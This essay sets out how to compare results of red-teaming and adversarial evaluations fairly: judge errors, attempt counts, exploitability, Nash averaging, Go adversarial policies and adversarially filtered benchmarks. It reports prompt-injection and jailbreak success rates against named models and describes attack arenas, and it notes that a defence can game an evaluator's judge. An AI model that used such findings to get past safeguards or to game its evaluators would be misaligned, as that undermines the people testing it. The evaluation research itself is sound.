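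Even when two systems face the same number of attempts per goal, which one appears safer can depend on that number. For example, each attempt against system A might independently have a 10% chance of success, whatever the goal, while attempts against system B always succeed on 20% of goals and never on the rest. With one attempt per goal, attackers achieve 10% of their goals against A and 20% against B. The figure for A rises to 19% with two attempts, 27% with three and 65% with ten, while the figure for B stays at 20%. A is therefore safer against attackers who make one or two attempts per goal, and B is safer against those who make more.

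Real systems lie between these extremes. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of the five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded practically every time, so some tasks must have been far harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern from a Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had a 4.7% chance, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

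The average success rate on a single attempt doesn't show how unevenly risk is spread over the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 models under 49 configurations, and for most of them the chance of success on a single attempt was about 20%. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts varied a great deal, because the configurations spread the same average risk differently.

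### Goals and judges

Even when two exercises have the same estimand, their results can be misleading if the list of requests is poor or the judge makes mistakes.

Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case. Seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A list like this makes a system that answers harmless questions look less safe than one that refuses them.

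Errors by the judge can be harder to notice. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

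| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The calculation for A is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge misses more successful attacks against A and counts more failed attacks as successes against B. A larger test would only make the false 14-point gap look more certain.

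If the error rates for each system are known, an evaluator can reverse the calculation:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 50% for both systems. For this correction, people must check a sample of responses from each system, because an average over both would hide the difference between them. The correction also enlarges random error. Dividing by 0.6 here turns each percentage point of sampling error in the measured rate into about 1.7 points in the estimate.

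False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are for many current models in single-attempt tests. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge detects 90% of these successes. If the judge also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes on one system and 4% on the other, the measured success rates will be about 1.9% and 4.9%. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts at each goal would record a success on about 40% of goals, even against a system that resists every attack.

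There is evidence that judges treat systems differently. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. The team also scored attacks on two other Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. The two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, and an evaluator using only one of them would have had no sign that the ranking was in doubt.

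A system's safeguards can also resemble the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a defence runs the evaluator's own judge on every answer and blocks whatever it flags. The system will then be rated perfectly safe, even if it gives harmful answers that the judge misses. A system with a different filter doesn't get this advantage, even if its filter is better.

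### What a low rate shows

Each genuine success proves that a system can fail, but a failed attack proves much less. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. If the 6,000 attempts were an independent random sample of the attacks that some group of people would make, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of that group's attacks would succeed. The calculation doesn't cover anyone outside the group. Even within the group, it isn't very reassuring, since at a rate of 0.05% another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

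Sampling and judging errors aside, a success rate is a lower limit on what a stronger attacker could achieve with the same goals. If attackers succeed 10% of the time against A and 30% against B, the best possible attacker might still succeed more often against A than against B.

The attackers in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues had widely different success rates. Opus won 14.3% of its battles against another copy of Opus, while GPT-5.4 won only 2.9% against the same defender. An evaluator who had used GPT-5.4 alone would have thought Opus much harder to break. Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks, so a low rate can partly reflect the attacker's own safety training.

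The same uncertainty affects comparisons between releases. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment found no successful attack in 200 attempts. It also reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The higher rates could come from a less secure model, a better attacker or harder tasks. A reader would have to rule out the last two before drawing any conclusion about the models.

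Differences between test conditions can be much larger than differences between models. Opus 4.6 had no failures in the coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent reads. Its sister models Terra and Luna failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the hidden attacks.

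### Equal budgets, unequal effort

One way to make two exercises comparable is to give both the same *attack budget*, which means everything an attacker may use against a system, including attempts, time, money, access and information. Matching only the number of attempts is not enough. In the experiment where some attackers could see earlier replies, both groups had 15 attempts, but only the group that saw the replies ever succeeded.

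Results also depend on whether the defender can remember earlier rounds. In a further experiment by Jain and colleagues, an attacker given the same instructions both times won 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each round, and 17 of 54 when it could remember the earlier rounds. A company should therefore not rely on a test that starts a new conversation after every attempt if its product keeps the conversation going, or on a test that keeps the conversation going if its product starts a new one.

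Previous experience is harder to equalise. For example, two systems, A and B, might each be vulnerable to exactly one of 20 plausible attacks, and a red team might be allowed to try five attacks on each. The team has never tested B, so it has a 25% chance of finding the weakness. But it has spent a year testing earlier versions of A and already knows that 15 of the 20 attacks don't work. It can try all five that remain, so it is certain to find the weakness. The team is more likely to succeed against A only because it has more experience with A, since the number of weaknesses and the number of attempts are the same for both systems.

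An evaluator can reduce this imbalance by choosing attackers who know neither system, or by letting the attackers practise on each system before the count begins. The team should practise until it stops improving, since equal practice time would preserve some of A's disadvantage. The order of testing also matters, because a team that attacks A first may learn something it can use against B. If several teams take part, half can start with each system.

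Whether to remove the imbalance depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In use, a popular product may face attackers who have studied it for years, while an obscure rival does not. A company estimating how often each product will fail in use should keep that difference in the test, but someone who wants to know which design would resist attack better if both were equally well known should remove it. A single exercise with attackers of mixed experience may estimate neither quantity.

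### Ways to make the results comparable

Reporting a *success curve*, which gives the success rate for every number of attempts up to the limit, removes the need to choose one number in advance. Jain and colleagues obtained such a curve by checking how many of their battles the attackers had won by each round:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
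| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Opus has a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.4 at rounds 3, 5 and 10, and a lower one at round 15. The difference at round 15 could easily be due to chance, so the data do not support ranking one model above the other. Gemini has the highest rate in every row, so its position does not depend on the choice of limit. By round 15 the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Opus no longer overlap. Even this result applies only to these scenarios and attackers. Jain and colleagues also caution that they used GPT models to adjust the difficulty of the scenarios, which may have affected the weaknesses the scenarios include.

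Success curves take little extra work, because an evaluator who has recorded every attempt can calculate them afterwards. But the early part of a 15-round curve may understate what a three-round attacker could do, because an attacker who knew that it had only three rounds might have used them differently. All three curves were also still rising at the end, so we can't tell from them how the systems would compare after 100 rounds.

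The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort when one attempt is an automated message and another takes an expert all day. Measuring the time or money spent before the first success puts both on a common scale. It is also more useful to a defender, since an attack that costs more than it gains may not be worth making. Jain and colleagues' battles took about 104 hours of running time and produced 108 successes, or roughly one per hour. But their logs did not record the charges for each model, so they could not report a cost in money.

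Comparing average times to success can be misleading when some teams never succeed. Suppose ten teams attack each of two systems. Nine teams break A, after five hours on average, while only one breaks B, after one hour. The average time to success is shorter for B, although B resisted nine teams. When patients are still alive at the end of a trial, medical researchers keep them in the analysis as people who survived at least that long. An evaluator can do the same with unsuccessful attacks, recording that the system resisted each one for at least as long as it lasted.

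An evaluator needs several independent teams to learn how much a result depends on the attacker, because neither curves nor costs show this. This is as true for automated tools as for people. In the CART tests of Kimi K2.6, for example, the choice of attacking model mattered more than the choice of judge. Thousands of attempts by one team can measure that team's performance very precisely but still give little idea of what another team would find. If several teams rank two systems in the same order, the ranking is much less likely to result from one team's habits or experience.

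Pooling the teams' discoveries gives a fuller list of weaknesses but doesn't necessarily make the comparison fairer. The three attacking models in the benchmark together found 25 distinct successful attacks on Opus, compared with 15 for the best attacker alone. Against Gemini they found 53, compared with 24. But the three together also had three times as many battles. Jain and colleagues counted two attacks as distinct if their wording differed at all, and on that definition the attackers never found the same one twice. That is weak evidence that they found different weaknesses. In the password scenario, for example, all three broke Opus. An evaluator who pools results should give every system the same set of teams and group together attacks that exploit the same fault.

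All of these methods rely on the judge, and the success curve is especially sensitive to its errors because each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and, where it matters, for each attack method. When successes are rare, people can check every one of them, as they could with the 108 here. This removes false alarms but doesn't find successes the judge missed, so they should also check a random sample of the attacks it counted as failures. The checkers should not know which system produced an answer, or their expectations may bias the comparison.

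Finally, the evaluator has to know which system the attackers faced. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, sometimes to block newly published attacks. If that happens between two exercises or during one, the results may describe systems that no longer exist. Running both exercises in the same period and repeating a few early attacks at the end would help detect such a change. If a company can supply a fixed version, the evaluator should use it for the whole comparison.

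## Should each policy face its own strongest opponent or a shared pool?

An evaluator can look for each policy's strongest opponent separately, or test every policy against the same pool of opponents. Game theorists have studied what each method measures, and the two can give opposite rankings even in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose a pool for rock-paper-scissors has ten players, of whom six always play scissors, two always play rock and two always play paper. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy that always plays rock beats six of them, draws with two and loses to two, for an average of 0.4. A policy that chooses evenly at random averages 0. But anyone who knows that the first policy always plays rock can play paper and win every game.

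The opponent that does best against a policy is its *best response*. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a policy's score against its best response with the *value* of the game, which is the highest score that any policy can guarantee. The shortfall is the policy's *exploitability*:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over opponents μ of v(π, μ),

where v(π, μ) is the average score of π against μ, and v* is the value of the game. A policy that guarantees v* is a *minimax policy*. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0, and the minimax policy is to choose evenly at random.

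| Policy | Average against the pool | Score against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.4 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool average predicts how each policy will do against these ten players, but exploitability is the better guide if the players can study the policy and change their moves.

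A minimax policy has low exploitability, but it can win much less against weak opponents than a best response would, because it isn't designed to exploit their mistakes. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable program for Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, against a learning program that was slightly more exploitable than one playing at random. The nearly unexploitable program won, but only about 30% as much as a best response would have.

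Two policies can also be equally exploitable but differ greatly in skill. A strong chess program that always loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, much as a red team might report how much effort its first success took.

### Exploitability and policy regret

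Exploitability is closely related to policy regret, the measure that lets each alternative policy produce its own history. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider an opponent that ignores the past and always plays the best response f(π) to the learner's current policy π. It knows the probabilities in the policy but not the move that will come up. If the learner uses policies π₁ to π_T, and π* is a minimax policy, the policy regret is

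Σ [v(π*, f(π*)) − v(π_t, f(π_t))].

The first term is always v*, and the second is the score of π_t against its best response. Each round therefore adds the exploitability of π_t to the policy regret. Always playing rock for ten rounds gives a policy regret of 10.

External regret would be 20, because the opponent always played paper and scissors would have beaten it every time. But if the learner had always played scissors, the opponent would have played rock.

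### Cycles and copies

With a shared pool, the results form a *score matrix* with a row for each policy and a column for each opponent. The average of a row is that policy's pool score. The lowest entry in the row is the policy's worst result in the pool, which may be much better than its score against a true best response.

Reducing each row to one number can lose information that matters. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined results between Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The entries show how often the program in the row won:

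| | AlphaGo with value network | AlphaGo with policy network | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network | – | 70% | 40% |
| AlphaGo with policy network | 30% | – | 100% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – |

The value-network version usually beat the policy-network version, the policy-network version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value-network version. No single ranking can predict all three winners. Elo ratings, which chess players use, give each player one number and predict results from the differences, with a 400-point lead meaning 10-to-1 odds. Here they predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

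When there are cycles, the average also depends on who is in the pool. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They express these results as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. An even match scores 0, a 99% chance scores about 4.6 and a 1% chance about −4.6. All three players average 0. If someone adds an exact copy of C, the averages become

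A: (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15
B: (−4.6 + 0 + 4.6 + 4.6)/4 = 1.15
C and its copy: (4.6 − 4.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.

B now looks best, although no policy plays differently. A developer could get the same advantage by filling the pool with copies of opponents that its own system beats.

A developer can also improve its chance of ranking first by entering copies of its own system. *Arenas* are websites that rank language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) reports that the top model on one arena beat the 20th only 58% of the time, so chance can easily affect the order. If two developers enter one model each and the models are equally good, each developer has a 50% chance of coming first. If one of them enters three copies instead, its chance rises to 75%, assuming that only luck separates the four entries. The paper proves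 that Bradley–Terry ranking, a standard method closely related to Elo, can be manipulated this way even when its model of voters is correct.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to stop copies from changing the ratings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert every win rate into log-odds, so that the entry for A against B is minus the entry for B against A.
2. Imagine a second game in which two people each choose a player from the matrix, or a random mixture of players, and receive the corresponding log-odds as their payoff.
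3. Find a mixture that no choice beats on average. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither person can gain by changing their choice alone. If several mixtures qualify, take the most even one.
4. Rate each player by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the three-player example, the mixture gives each player a weight of 1/3, and all the ratings are 0. After C is copied, A and B keep their weights of 1/3, while C and its copy get 1/6 each. A's rating is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other ratings are also 0. If one player is more likely than not to beat each of the others, it gets all the weight, and the others are rated by their results against it.

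The method also works when the columns are tasks. One person chooses among the systems, and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for those systems. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games and found that the human tied for first place with the best programs of the time. They concluded that the programs had seemed superior because the set of games favoured them.

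Small changes in the data can change the ratings a lot, as another of their examples shows. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1.5, while A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest advantage over A, there is a cycle and all three are rated 0. If A has the slightest advantage, it gets all the weight and B's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of beating A. A few extra games between A and C could therefore move B from a tie for first to last place by a wide margin.

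Ignoring copies can also be a mistake. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging may rate systems on only a few tasks and cannot give important tasks more weight. If 90 of 100 customers ask for the same kind of help with email, a company estimating its failure rate should count all 90, but Nash averaging would treat them as a single task.

### Game-theoretic ratings of language models

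A comparison on an arena involves two models and a prompt, so *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to three players. Two players choose models, each aiming for the better answer, and the third is rewarded for choosing prompts that separate the two models. With three players, different equilibria can produce different ratings, and choosing the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly no longer prevents copies from affecting the ratings. If a player has one version of choice X and three of choice Y, an even spread puts 75% of the weight on Y. The paper therefore uses a measure of evenness that accounts for copies.

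They tested the method on 17 models from 2024 and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own writing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the ratings resist copies than that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although in their tests the rankings changed gradually as the copies became less exact.

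Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, object that rating models directly against tasks, as Nash averaging does, judges them on the hardest tasks. They also use two model players and a task player, but they don't have to choose one equilibrium. Their method looks for a joint pattern of play in which switching to any fixed choice would lower a player's payoff as much as possible. A model's rating is the change in payoff from switching to it, so the best possible rating is 0. On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four 2024 models with different strengths tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tie is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what the model will be used for, but a buyer who only needs summaries should look at the summarising scores.

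Two 2026 papers continue this work. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* adapts a voting method that selects a random mixture of candidates that no other candidate would beat on average. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* lets the equilibrium vary with the context, such as the kind of request. In its tests on language models and simulated driving, this approach was more accurate than methods that allowed cycles but ignored context, or that used context but assumed a single ranking.

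### The Go experiments

Reweighting a score matrix can't account for an opponent that isn't in it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their best opponent used less than 14% of the compute that KataGo's training had used, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs could beat it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness before, so a pool of ordinary players would probably have missed it.

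Later attempts at repair worked mainly against opponents that already existed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developers added positions from the earlier attack to its training. The original opponent then won no games, but after further training it won 92%. The second repair alternated between training attackers and training the program for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, still won 81% of its games. The third replaced the program's type of neural network, and an opponent retrained against the new version won 78% of its games.

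The repairs did make attacks take more resources, and some of the new attackers did worse when the program searched more positions per move. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. To compare results, an evaluator therefore has to fix both the number of positions the program searches and the attacker's resources.

### A best response is hard to find

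Nobody can calculate KataGo's exact exploitability, because the calculation would have to cover around 10^170 possible positions. Evaluators of such systems have to use the strongest opponent they can find instead. The best response does at least as well as that opponent, so the measured exploitability is a lower bound, just as an attack success rate is.

How tight the bound is depends on both the search method and the policy. Timbers and colleagues compared two search methods on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. An older method with built-in poker rules found 99% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, but only 65% for a player who moves at random. Their own learning method found 69% for the player who always calls and 99% for the random player. Using the same search on both policies therefore doesn't guarantee equally tight bounds.

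A failed search for an exploit can make a weak policy look unexploitable. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and tried to exploit versions of it from different stages of training. They succeeded against an early version but not against later ones. The finished program was still far weaker than the best chess programs, and they suspect their attacker failed because it never won a game and so had no wins to start learning from.

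The same caution applies to language models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks again found far more failures than static ones.

### Arenas for attackers and defenders

Some recent platforms let evaluators pair any attacker with any defender. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes one in which the defender is a filter around a target model. In each round the attacker sends a message, the filter can block or change it, the target answers, and a judge scores the result. The target holds invented secrets, so the judge can check whether a leak is real.

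When the filter blocks a message, the platform still generates the target's answer and scores it without delivering it. This shows whether the filter stopped a dangerous attack or a harmless one. The platform also records whether the filter or the target prevented a failure. In one run of 30 rounds, a very simple filter blocked nothing but still had a perfect defence rate, because the target refused every request.

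Shen and colleagues ran one attacker against four filters and four target models, although they did not test every combination. They cleared the attacker's memory before each pairing of filter and target, then let it adapt for 30 rounds. With the weakest filter, the attacker's success rate was 0% on one target and 70% on another, so two filters tested on different targets are not comparable. The results are also noisy (three runs of one pairing gave 20%, 0% and 20%) and come from one main attacker.

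### Testing every attack on every system

The arena does not yet test whether attacks found on one target work on another. This test, a *cross-replay*, can reveal when a search has failed. In the earlier example, system A's own attackers succeed 10% of the time and system B's succeed 30% of the time. If B's attackers succeed 25% of the time against A, the search on A must have missed a stronger attack, and the lower bound for A rises from 10% to 25%.

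Tseng and colleagues found a case like this in Go. They played the attackers from each of the nine rounds of repair against the versions of the program from every round. The program usually beat the attackers it had already trained against and usually lost to the next one. Versions 5, 6 and 8 seemed to be exceptions, since the attackers trained against them did relatively poorly. But the final attacker beat all three, even when these versions had a lot of time to compute each move. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three versions were no more robust than the last one, and that the attackers trained against them had stopped improving during training.

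A low success rate in cross-replay is weaker evidence. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Yet people who learned the strategy from its games later beat both. The two programs shared KataGo's weakness, but an opponent trained only against KataGo rarely exploited it in them.

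Cross-replay therefore works best as an addition to separate searches. An evaluator can search for attacks on each system with the same budget, try every attack on every system, and continue each search from the attacks that worked best. The highest success rate found against each system is still only a lower bound, but it no longer depends on a single search. Chance will inflate the highest of many noisy rates, so the evaluator needs to rerun the winning attack in fresh trials before using its rate in the comparison.

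## Is a benchmark built against one model fair to the others?

A benchmark built against one model works like a permanent cross-replay. Its builders collect questions that a model M gets wrong, then give them to every other model. In the earlier notation, M's score is S(M, M) and another model N's score is S(N, M).

Benchmark builders can use a model to select difficult questions in two ways. They can have people write questions while the model answers them and keep the ones it gets wrong, or they can take an existing set and remove the questions the model answers easily. Both methods spread around 2020, as language models overtook human scores on standard tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined the consequences of each.

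The best-known written set is Adversarial NLI, which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote examples in three rounds, against BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, and saw at once whether the model had answered each one correctly. Before each round, the researchers trained the model on all the examples collected so far. In the same year, Max Bartolo and colleagues published "Beat the AI", a study in which people wrote a separate set of reading-comprehension questions against each of three models. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, an online platform where people can keep writing questions against new models.

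### Selection on past failure

A small example shows how choosing questions that M failed affects M's score. Suppose M and N each know the answers to 500 of 1,000 draft questions. A model that knows an answer gives it 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't know it is still right 10% of the time. Both models would score 50% on the full set. The builders ask M each question once and keep the ones it fails:

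| Who knows the answer | Draft questions | Questions kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 300 | 30 |
| Only M | 200 | 20 |
| Only N | 200 | 180 |
| Neither | 300 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

M scored zero on the 500 remaining questions. If it took them again, it would have a 90% chance of answering correctly on 50 of them and a 10% chance on the other 450, so it would average 90 correct answers, or 18%. N has a 90% chance on 210 of them and a 10% chance on the rest, so it would average 43.6%.

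M scores 18% on the retest because some of its original failures were bad luck. N still leads by 25.6 points because the filter also favoured questions whose answers M doesn't know. If M and N had known the same answers, N would have scored 18% too. If M always gave the same answer to the same question, it would score zero on every retest.

N's own score also fell, from 50% to 43.6%, because the filter kept most of the questions that neither model can reliably answer. So the benchmark is harder for both models, but much more so for M.

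Adversarial NLI shows signs of this effect. Random guessing among its three labels is right about a third of the time. Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on ordinary NLI data and tested them on the second and third rounds. Most scored near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, even though the crowdworkers had faced a different copy of it. Lack of ability alone would not make a model do worse than guessing, so the crowdworkers had probably chosen questions that RoBERTa-Large tends to get wrong.

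### AFLite with 18 models

Writing questions by hand is expensive, so few handwritten sets differ only in the model people wrote against. Filtering is easier to repeat with many models. Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a filter that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020. AFLite first converts each example into an *adversary model*'s internal numerical representation of it. It then trains 64 simple classifiers on these representations, each on a different random part of the data. For each example, it checks how many of the classifiers that didn't train on it predict the right label. It removes the example if at least 75% of them do, and repeats the process on the remaining examples until few easy ones are left. Phang and colleagues adapted the procedure so that the classifiers never trained on the test examples they were filtering.

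They ran AFLite with 18 adversary models on two NLI datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries grew stronger, perhaps because different examples are easy for weak and strong models.

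The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. Part of this is probably noise. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the NLI datasets, so a few answers could move a model several places. But Phang and colleagues also ranked each model on the set it had filtered. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, the models typically dropped several places compared with the full test, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because it would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up.

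The filter also tended to keep examples on which people disagree. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI test example, and at least three had to agree for the example to count. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full test set, but only 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. These examples may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. If an example is ambiguous, a model can lose a point for choosing an answer that two of the five people chose. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

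Mislabelled examples survive the filter because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 80% of questions correctly. The filter keeps about 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

The models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most were of a type built to classify text, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. The selection effect itself doesn't depend on a model's size or type. In the version published in 2022, Phang and colleagues added a third method, which alters existing examples until a model fails, and again found that rankings could depend heavily on the adversary.

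### Can more rounds fix the benchmark?

A benchmark built against an old model gets easier as models improve, so platforms such as Dynabench start another round with a newer model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much such rounds can improve the models trained on them.

In their *sequential* setup, developers train a model on the current data, annotators find its mistakes, and the organisers mix them into the data for the next round. Developers can always reduce the error rate on the current data to some level ε, but not to zero. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer. The basic version assumes that the labels are correct and that annotators find every kind of mistake.

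With ε = 1%, the first model fails on at most 1% of cases. These failures make up half of the data in the second round. The second model's error rate on that data is also at most 1%, so it can repeat at most 2% of the first model's failures. The two models therefore fail together on at most 1% × 2% = 0.02% of cases. By the same reasoning, the third model fails together with the first on at most 0.03% of cases and with the second on at most 0.06%. A vote among the three models is wrong only when at least two of them fail, so its error rate is at most 0.11%. In general, the bound is proportional to ε².

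Progress can stall after three rounds because each new batch of mistakes reduces the weight of the earlier ones. If 20 batches each make up 5% of the data and ε is 5%, the newest model can fail on one whole batch and still reach its target. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any sequential design there are cases in which the error of the vote stays above ε²/8, however many rounds follow. This is a worst-case result, but in their simulations on an image dataset and on SNLI, the error also levelled off above zero, even though a perfect score was possible.

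They also studied a *hierarchical* design, which runs the three-round process three times and takes a vote among the three results. Each run starts from data that include the mistakes of the earlier runs. This reduces the error bound to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of annotation instead of three. The three runs can't happen in parallel, because the annotators might find the same weaknesses in each.

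Wrong labels make the problem worse in theory too. If more than a fraction ε of the original data has random labels, these examples soon make up a substantial part of the benchmark, because no model can learn to predict them correctly.

Shirali and colleagues studied whether dynamic benchmarks lead to better models, not whether they compare models fairly. But if a new model can forget what was learned in earlier rounds, its score on the latest round is a poor measure of its overall ability. An evaluator should also test it on the earlier rounds and on ordinary data.

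### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, used several models to filter submissions. According to Phan and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if all the models failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

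Four of the filtering models appear in the published results for text-only questions:

| Model | In the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The filtering models' scores come from retests, like M's 18% in the example. Phan and colleagues attribute such non-zero scores to chance variation in the models' answers, and they chose not to filter further to remove the questions that models got right on the retest.

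The two highest scores belong to models outside the filter, but both are also newer than o1. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.7 points over o1 is smaller than either model's margin of error. Scale AI's April 2025 leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, lists Llama 3.2 90B, which was not in the filter, at 5.5% and o1-mini, which was, at 4.1%. A filter that put o1-mini at a disadvantage would be expected to produce a gap in this direction, but these margins overlap too. These results can't be used to measure the size of the disadvantage, because the exam leaves out the questions that the filtering models answered correctly.

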